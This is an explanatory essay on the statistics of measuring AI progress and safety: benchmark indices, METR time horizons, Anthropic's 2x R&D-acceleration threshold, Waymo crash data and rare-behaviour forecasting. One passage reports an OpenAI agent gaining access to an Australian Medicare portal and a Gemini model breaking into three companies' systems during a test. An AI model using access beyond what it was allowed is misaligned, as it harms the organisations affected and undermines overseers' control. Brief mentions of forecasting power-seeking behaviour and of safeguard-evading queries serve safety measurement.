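The units of the scale still depend on the formula. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares Epoch's index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. If the formula stretched the top of the scale, steady progress would look like acceleration.

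### An alarm within three months

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon their method would detect an acceleration. In each simulation, capability rose along a straight line until a certain date and then along a steeper one, while new benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. Using only the resulting scores, they estimated each model's capability, then fitted two joined lines to the leading models, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. They counted a detection when the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

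With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times its baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little, perhaps because even a very large acceleration can't be detected until new models come out.

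The method also produced many false alarms. In simulations without acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and from 14 to 54 percent of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. One likely reason is the small number of leading models. Epoch AI lists four record-setting models between September 2024 and mid-April 2025, so two or three months of data would contain only one or two. A line through so few points can easily be twice as steep as the true trend.

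Under Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real doubling by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, a 38 percent false-alarm rate would limit that multiplier to 2.6, so an alarm would raise the probability of a doubling from 10 percent to only 23 percent. If the false-alarm rate were 5 percent instead, an alarm would raise it to 69 percent.

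A stricter rule would give fewer false alarms but detect changes more slowly, the same trade-off as with CUSUM. Ho and colleagues call their rule ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. This was just under the method's threshold of 2, so it didn't count as a detection. But if the pace had exactly doubled, noise would leave the estimated ratio below 2 about half the time. The result is therefore what one would expect from a real doubling, although the simulations suggest that chance could produce a ratio near 2 fairly often.

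Finding the bend also took hindsight. The data ran to late 2025, about a year and a half after the bend. A straight line that the team fitted to the data up to September 2024, five months after the bend, slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

### Later evidence on the 2024 acceleration

Later analyses have strengthened the case that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version of the scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates in its newsletter that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also finds a similar acceleration, of 40 percent from October 2024, in the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is only partly independent evidence because it covers many of the same models.

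In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. This guards against choosing a curve that matches the past only because it is flexible. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best fit was two separate straight lines, and the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

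Reasoning models have raised the record by 14 points a year since September 2024, while other models have improved by 6 points a year. The overall pace could have increased because a faster-improving type of model took the lead, without either type speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar pattern in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total grows. This kind of acceleration stops once the faster group makes up nearly all of the total.

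Since September 2024, Epoch AI's index has risen along a straight line, which points to one past acceleration rather than a continuing one. But the method assumes a single break in the trend, and Epoch AI notes that real accelerations might be more gradual. A gradual increase would be harder to distinguish from a straight line.

### Why one time horizon says little about the trend

METR's time horizon has more familiar units than an index. It is the length of task that an AI model completes with 50 percent success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rates and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

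Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. Now suppose we want to know whether time horizons double every seven months or every four. The two trends diverge by

12/4 − 12/7 = 3.0 − 1.7 = 1.3 doublings a year.

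If both trends start from the same point, the gap between them takes about a year to reach half the width of the interval. Until then, a measurement in the middle of the interval can't rule out either trend. The actual interval is lopsided, so a reading of 16 hours that matched the faster trend could exclude the slower one after about 8 months, but one that matched the slower trend could exclude the faster one only after about 17 months. One measurement would have an 80 percent chance of telling the trends apart after about 18 months.

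Testing a new model every two months would cut the wait to about a year if the measurements were equally precise and their errors independent. But the errors are not independent, because every model attempts the same tasks. If people took unusually long over a few of the hardest tasks, for example, all the best models would appear to have longer time horizons than they really do.

The interval is so wide because the suite contains few tasks near the model's time horizon. Tasks that a model almost always completes show that its horizon is longer than those tasks, but not how much longer. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent on five tasks would complete at least four of them 19 percent of the time, and at most one of them another 19 percent of the time. With 50 such tasks, the standard error of its measured success rate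 would fall from 22 percentage points to 7.

Epoch's scores have the same weakness. In the scoring formula, an error of one percentage point changes the estimated capability about 13 times as much at a score of 98 percent as at 50 percent. A few faulty questions can therefore distort comparisons between models near the maximum score. Harder tests would solve both problems, but long tasks are expensive to build and time, and a new set of tasks can itself cause a jump in the series.

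Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes Joel Becker of METR on the very wide interval for another model, Claude Opus 4.6: "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there."

### Monitoring cyber capability as models come out

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks hacking ability by estimating the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and later revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then exceeded both trends, but the institute said it was "too early to tell" whether they marked a new trend.

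The first revision had already raised the implied growth from about 2.8-fold a year to 5.9-fold. Caution about the next one was reasonable, because even if the trend with a 4.7-month doubling time were correct, two models with independent errors would both land above it a quarter of the time. Their distance above the trend is better evidence, but it is hard to measure when a model can complete most of the available tasks.

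Waiting for more models also has a drawback. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold during another six months of data collection. An agency that has to prepare defences may therefore want to act on weaker evidence than it would need to announce a new trend.

### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

Detecting a clear acceleration does not establish its cause. AI companies buy more computing power, hire more researchers and discover better methods, all of which can speed up progress. The possibility that AI itself is speeding up AI research gets the most attention because each better model could help build the next one sooner.

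Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for a change in the pace of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automating research caused the speed-up, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

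The table shows how the assessments changed during 2026. The first two rows come from *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The September figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop just described. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the last two documents.

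| Date | Document | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2, but exceeding 2 is "plausible" |
| September | Safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5; threshold not met |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Around 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
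| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing | Threshold met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The last two rows are consistent because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The threshold takes expected progress into account, so Anthropic could declare it met before the observed data were conclusive.

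METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. If so, Anthropic took about four months to detect the change, even with daily access to its own data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public August report understated the acceleration.

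### How strong the evidence for a doubling is

METR's November assessment is the most detailed outside evidence so far. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An acceleration is therefore detectable at Anthropic, since the interval excludes 1, but whether the pace has doubled is still uncertain because the interval includes 2. Distinguishing a true ratio of 1.9 from 2 with 80 percent power would require a standard error about nine times smaller.

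The interval also leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternative choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

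Catching up could add to the effect, because a company that starts behind its rivals and overtakes them will show an acceleration even if the industry's frontier advances at a constant pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions two more of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

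Some of the evidence is not public. According to thezvi, an analyst who looks only at public models can argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Mythos. METR also had scores for three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says these models finished training between July and October. Adding new internal models raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. For outsiders, the time between training and release is a publication lag, like the wait for company accounts in Denmark.

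### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration today. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one.

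Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

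Another approach is to estimate how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra notes that capability depends on both training compute and software. If each normally supplies half of progress and compute grows no faster, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and this computing power matter equally, tripling software progress without more computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, but raises her estimate for today to about ten because good ideas become harder to find.

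In the same simple model, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, software progress would speed up by a factor of 1.4 and total progress by a factor of 1.2. Doubling productivity would be a large change in how people work, but its effect on progress would be difficult to detect in an index whose estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. A twelvefold increase in productivity would speed up total progress by a factor of 2.2.

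Anthropic's staff reported a speedup from AI of about twelvefold in informal Slack polls, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, and a company does not necessarily speed up as much as its individual staff do.

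Output data are less subjective, but not much easier to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, even counting only the effect of coding agents. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. The software study described earlier gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because it found that coding activity rose far more than finished releases.

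Randomised experiments would measure the speed-up directly, but they have become harder to run. In METR's early 2025 trial, software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval of 2 to 39 percent. A later round showed some evidence of a speed-up. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI now, but calls the new data very weak evidence of how much, because lower pay changed who took part and recorded task times became unreliable when developers ran several AI agents at once (METR, 2026).

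In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, however, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That is a reason to doubt a general acceleration, although this evidence concerns a different company and predates METR's assessment. Anthropic's index measures well-specified tasks, and models could improve quickly at those while making little progress on the less defined parts of research.

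### Series that only the companies can measure

The data most directly relevant to the pace of AI progress come from the AI companies. Epoch, METR and the AI Security Institute can test models they have access to, but Anthropic produces its own index scores, code counts and staff polls. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this could help people follow the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurement without access to the models.

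The companies have incentives to overstate progress and to understate it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like evidence of rapid progress. But it also plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything its AI does in its own development by the time it crosses its threshold, which gives it a reason to report a figure just below 2. A fixed test set, a baseline period chosen in advance and regular publication would leave less room for either bias. Outside evaluators would still need access to unreleased models, since the figure was 1.7 or 1.9 depending on whether those were included.

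## Rare events and safety statistics

Most of the series discussed so far have a new figure every month, quarter or model release. Safety data are mostly counts of events, and the worst events are so rare that a count can stay at zero for years. Driverless cars are the best example of how much such data can reveal, because they have a long record and can be compared with human drivers.

### What a record of zero events can show

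Suppose every trial has the same small probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. A trial could be a mile of driving or one answer from a chatbot. The probability of getting through n trials without harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. If we treat a probability below 5 percent as too surprising, the highest plausible p is the one for which e^(−np) = 0.05. This gives np = 3.0, so

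95 percent upper limit on p = 3/n.

If 1,000 trials produce no harmful events, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. For n trials, this upper limit is about 3/n with no harmful events, 4.7/n with one, and 6.3/n with two.

Once some events have occurred, the precision of the estimated rate depends on how many there are. A random count typically varies by about its square root, so 100 events give the rate to within about 10 percent, but four give it only to within about 50 percent. If an event happens on average once every 100 million miles, observing 100 of them takes about 10 billion miles.

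### How many miles driverless cars need

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

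The test requires at least 275 million miles without a death, and even a safe fleet could easily fail it. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of passing.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive if deaths did occur. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent takes (1.96/0.20)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To show that a fleet's rate λ is lower than the human rate H, with 80 percent power, the required distance is

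n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.84) / (H − λ))².

This resembles the earlier step formula, but uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the test is only for an improvement. If the fleet's death rate is 20 percent lower, n is about 11 billion miles. The study also gives a figure of 5 billion miles, which provides only 50 percent power.

| What a fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
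| Rate no higher than human, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Improvement, if the true rate is 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
| Improvement, if the true rate is 80 percent lower | 580 million | 8 million | 3 million |

The first three rows come from Kalra and Paddock. The last row is an additional calculation that uses exact probabilities, because their formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few events. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes about 20 times as long if it is slightly safer as it does if it is much safer.

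Kalra and Paddock converted these distances into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. The fleet would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. They concluded that companies could not test-drive their cars enough before release to prove them safe, at least in terms of deaths and injuries.

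### Ten years later

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 without such proof. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas, according to Waymo's safety website, up from 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). At that rate, about 4 million miles a week, the fleet should have passed 275 million in July.

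That is about nine times the annual mileage of RAND's hypothetical fleet. An engineer on the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pointed out that 100,000 cars driving one hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. The required mileage follows from statistics, but the time needed to drive it depends on the assumed fleet size.

At least one person died in a crash involving a Waymo car before Waymo reached 275 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes of highly automated vehicles in federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after he ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. That article counts one death in the reports for June 2025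 to May 2026. Neither source covers January to May 2025, so the total may be higher.

At RAND's national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. Even if the motorcyclist's death was the only one involving a Waymo car, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none over that distance about 20 percent of the time. A fleet with one death needs to drive about 435 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. Waymo says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths as a separate category.

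Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that deaths would take a very long time to assess. Injuries took much less time than their headline example suggests, because Waymo's reduction in injuries was around 80 percent, not the 20 percent used in that example.

### Which results are significant

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported the first significant results after only 7.14 million miles, driven up to the end of October 2023. Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or about three in total. At the study's human rate of about 2.8 per million miles, there would have been about 20, so the reduction was 85 percent. With 20 expected, three or fewer would happen by chance only about 3 times in a million. A later version of the study put the reduction at 80 percent, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

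After 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer insurance claims for property damage than human drivers and none for bodily injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that after 25.3 million miles the reductions were 88 percent for property damage and 92 percent for bodily injury, both statistically significant.

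*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo researchers' latest peer-reviewed study of crash reports, covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. At the human crash rates Waymo now uses, human drivers would have about 12 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over that distance, enough to detect a large reduction but not a small one.

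On its website, Waymo applies the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. It reports the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the underlying counts. The intervals below use those counts and assume the human rate is known exactly, so they are slightly too narrow.

| Outcome | Expected crashes at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
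| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

All three reductions are clearly significant overall, but results for individual cities can be misleading. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so it reports a 100 percent reduction in each. The 3/n rule shows how much the strength of the evidence differs between these cities.

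| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Expected serious crashes at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | Highest plausible rate, relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 1 in 24,000 | 70% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% | 16% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% | 58% higher |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of an improvement, but the Atlanta record is compatible with Waymo's cars being considerably more dangerous than human drivers. Austin is borderline because Waymo uses stricter two-sided intervals, which replace 3/n with about 3.7/n.

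### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, read reports of individual crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than human drivers' rate in the same areas. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

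Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, so the 95 percent interval for the reduction is roughly 60 to 76 percent. The study is a preprint and relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, but its judgements about individual crashes are independent of the company.

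The IIHS results differ most from Waymo's in Austin and San Francisco. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS found Waymo's crash rate slightly higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the sample was small, and 35 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco. Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin and 90 percent fewer in San Francisco. The figures cover different periods and types of crash, and they also use different baselines. Waymo's baseline gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area. If crowded central streets have more crashes per mile, as Waymo's researchers found, the IIHS baseline is too low and its results understate the improvement. But Waymo's larger figures depend heavily on an adjustment that its own researchers developed.

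### Objections to the human baseline

The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Suppose a sober, attentive driver has half the average injury-crash rate. Waymo's rate is 18 percent of the average, so it would still be 64 percent lower than that driver's. The average is the right baseline for estimating how a city's injuries would change if robotaxis replaced typical driving, but a careful driver deciding whether to take one should compare it with a sober, attentive driver.

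Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with the average car on the road mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The insurance study also compared Waymo with recent car models, and the reductions were nearly as large, at 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for bodily injury, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

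Road type is harder to rule out as a partial explanation for the reduction in injuries. According to Jacobs, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent for human drivers, and lower speeds make crashes less severe. Both Waymo and IIHS leave out freeways, but speeds still vary among the remaining streets.

Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. However, airbag deployments do not depend on whether anyone is inside, and they fell by the same 82 percent.

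Human drivers do not report every crash, so Waymo raises its estimate of their injury crash rate by assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would fall from 82 percent to 74 percent.

The unit used to count crashes matters more. US drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, they have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Compared with the first figure, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles.

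Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that entered a freeway by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in a lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison would leave this crash out, even though the stopped car helped cause it. Police data on human drivers also omit such crashes, so the omission biases the comparison only if driverless cars cause them more often than human drivers do.

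In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) also argues that there are better ways to prevent traffic deaths. The title's claim is accurate for deaths but hard to defend for injuries in the cities where Waymo has driven most.

### Minor crashes as a substitute for deaths

Kalra and Paddock's figures work out to about 71 reported injuries and 174 reported crashes for every death. If driverless cars had the same ratios, analysts could estimate their death rate from injuries, which would give about 70 times as many events to count.

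But the ratio of deaths to injuries depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 percent below the human rate at intersections, but only 48 percent below it for rear-end crashes. The motorcyclist's death in 2025 began with a rear-end crash. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. A fleet with an unusual mix of crashes may therefore have an unusual ratio.

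The mildest collisions are the least useful substitute for rarer, more severe ones. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reported to regulators, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Serious injuries are a better substitute. Waymo's 95 percent reduction in serious injuries gives no sign that its advantage shrinks as crashes get worse, but that figure is based on three crashes.

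Researchers can also use simulation to get evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. However, the simulations covered only crashes that human drivers had, and driverless cars may fail in new ways.

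The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials, but a faulty software update could cause thousands of cars to make the same mistake at once. Waymo's 271 million miles also combine many software versions. Testing each version separately would avoid mixing them, but would leave far fewer miles for each test.

### Counts of harms that AI may increase

Waymo publishes its mileage, so analysts can calculate a rate. Most records of AI-related harm have no such denominator, and the counts themselves depend on people noticing and reporting what happened:

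recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share reported.

Suppose actual incidents rise by 20 percent and the share that someone notices rises from 30 to 45 percent. Recorded incidents then rise by 80 percent, mostly because of better detection.

Raw counts of federal crash reports can mislead, even though companies are legally required to file them. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records of crashes involving highly automated vehicles. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded events that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driver, which left 736. Only about 160 of those (22 percent) were serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. In June 2025 the regulator raised the threshold for reporting, so an analyst who compared raw counts before and after could mistake the effect of the new rule for an improvement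 in safety.

IIHS president David Harkey said the federal data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae. Teoh and colleagues say their method of reading every report is unsustainable as the numbers grow.

Public databases of AI incidents are harder to interpret because they rely heavily on news coverage. Reporters may ignore a type of harm until a striking case occurs, then lose interest once the harm becomes common. The number of recorded incidents could therefore jump while the harm is still rare and fall as it spreads.

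The number of published software vulnerabilities can rise while the risk falls. It includes only flaws that somebody has found, so it rises if AI helps defenders find more of them, even when the software contains no more than before. Security improves if developers then fix those flaws. The rapid growth in AI's hacking ability makes more attacks plausible, but a rising count of vulnerabilities is not evidence that more attacks are happening. The share of published flaws that attackers exploit, and how soon they exploit them, would be more informative.

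Attack counts depend on detection and disclosure rules, and attackers rarely reveal which tools they used. Even a large, real increase could therefore be hard to attribute to AI. Cyber-insurance claims might help, as claims did for Waymo, because insurers know how many policies they have sold. Insurers would still need to know whether AI played a part in each attack.

### Harms that take months to come to light

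Two cases from 2026 show that an incident can take months to be reported or confirmed. In June, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report about it in September. In May, one of Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems during a test, which was confirmed only in September.

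The lags were about three and four months. Each includes the time before anyone noticed and the further time before anyone told the people affected or the public. Better monitoring shortens only the first part, while reporting deadlines mainly shorten the second.

Known lags are also shorter on average than lags overall, because an incident enters the average only once it comes to light. In September, nobody outside the companies could have known about a May incident that would take a year to surface.

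This delay can make a growing problem seem to shrink. Suppose incidents increase by 50 percent every quarter and take an average of four months to come to light, with the same chance of discovery in each month. At the end of the third quarter, the record would look like this:

| Quarter | Actual incidents | Incidents known so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 17 |
| Second | 30 | 20 |
| Third | 45 | 13 |

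Known incidents fall by a third in the latest quarter, when actual incidents are rising fastest. Counting incidents by the date of disclosure avoids this false decline, but the resulting trend is several months old. Statisticians can also use the disclosure lags of earlier incidents to estimate how many are still hidden, provided the lags have not changed.

Hidden incidents also weaken the 3/n rule. If only 30 percent of harmful events have been discovered so far, finding none in n trials gives an upper limit of about 10/n instead of 3/n.

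### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

An AI company may test a model on a few thousand queries before millions of people use it. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful response, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000. A billion queries from users could then produce 3 million harmful responses.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and co-authors, describes a way to learn more from the same test. A language model generates its responses at random according to probabilities, so a query can be dangerous even if every response to it so far has been safe. The paper estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measured even when it is far too small for the behaviour to appear in the test.

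The next step is to see how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the worst flood in a century, predicts a regular pattern. If p is the highest probability among n queries, −ln(p) falls by roughly the same proportion every time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, it falls by 30 percent each time:

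| Number of queries | −ln(p) | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 14 | 8 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 8 in 1,000 |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no harmful response. But an analyst who measured the probabilities could fit the pattern to the first two rows and forecast that the worst of a million queries would produce a harmful response about 0.8 percent of the time.

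The paper tested its forecasts on behaviours including helping users make dangerous chemicals and seeking power. The forecasts were useful for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the tests had used, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment would require forecasting for a million times as many.

Small errors in the fitted pattern also have larger effects the further the forecast extends. If −ln(p) fell by 25 percent at each step instead of 30 percent, the highest probability among a million queries would be about 0.2 percent, a quarter of the original forecast. The paper's forecasts did not include uncertainty estimates. Jones and co-authors suggest adding them, and checking how well the extreme-value pattern fits in each case, as possible improvements.

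The method assumes that test queries resemble the ones users will send. Companies can improve the match by drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. This would not help much if many users started searching for queries that get around a model's safeguards, since those queries could be far more dangerous than any in the test.

Jones and co-authors propose continuing the measurements after release. The highest elicitation probability observed so far would show how close a model was to producing the behaviour, and the company could update its forecast as new queries arrived. If it can measure a behaviour's probability, the company could then act before the first harmful response instead of months after it.

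## How forecasts of visible AI effects have fared

The waiting times in earlier sections come from formulas and from a few past shifts in productivity. Another check is to compare predictions of when the effects of AI, or of computers before it, would show up in the data with what happened. Many of these predictions are hard to check because they lack details needed to tell whether they were right.

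### What makes a forecast scorable

A scorable forecast needs a named data series, a threshold, a deadline, a data vintage and a rule for attribution. A probability also helps, because no outcome would prove wrong a forecast that AI "could" transform the economy.

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill made a bet with unusually clear terms, and three other people joined. According to *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession is not enough. If output per person fell by 10 percent and then rose by 15 percent, it would be only 3.5 percent above its old peak. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it should expect to gain only if the chance of such growth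 is above 20 percent.

The result of a bet with a lower threshold can depend on which release of the data is used. For example, US productivity growth for 1996 was later revised upward, so a prediction of more than 2 percent would have been wrong according to the data available in 1997 but right according to the data available in 2007.

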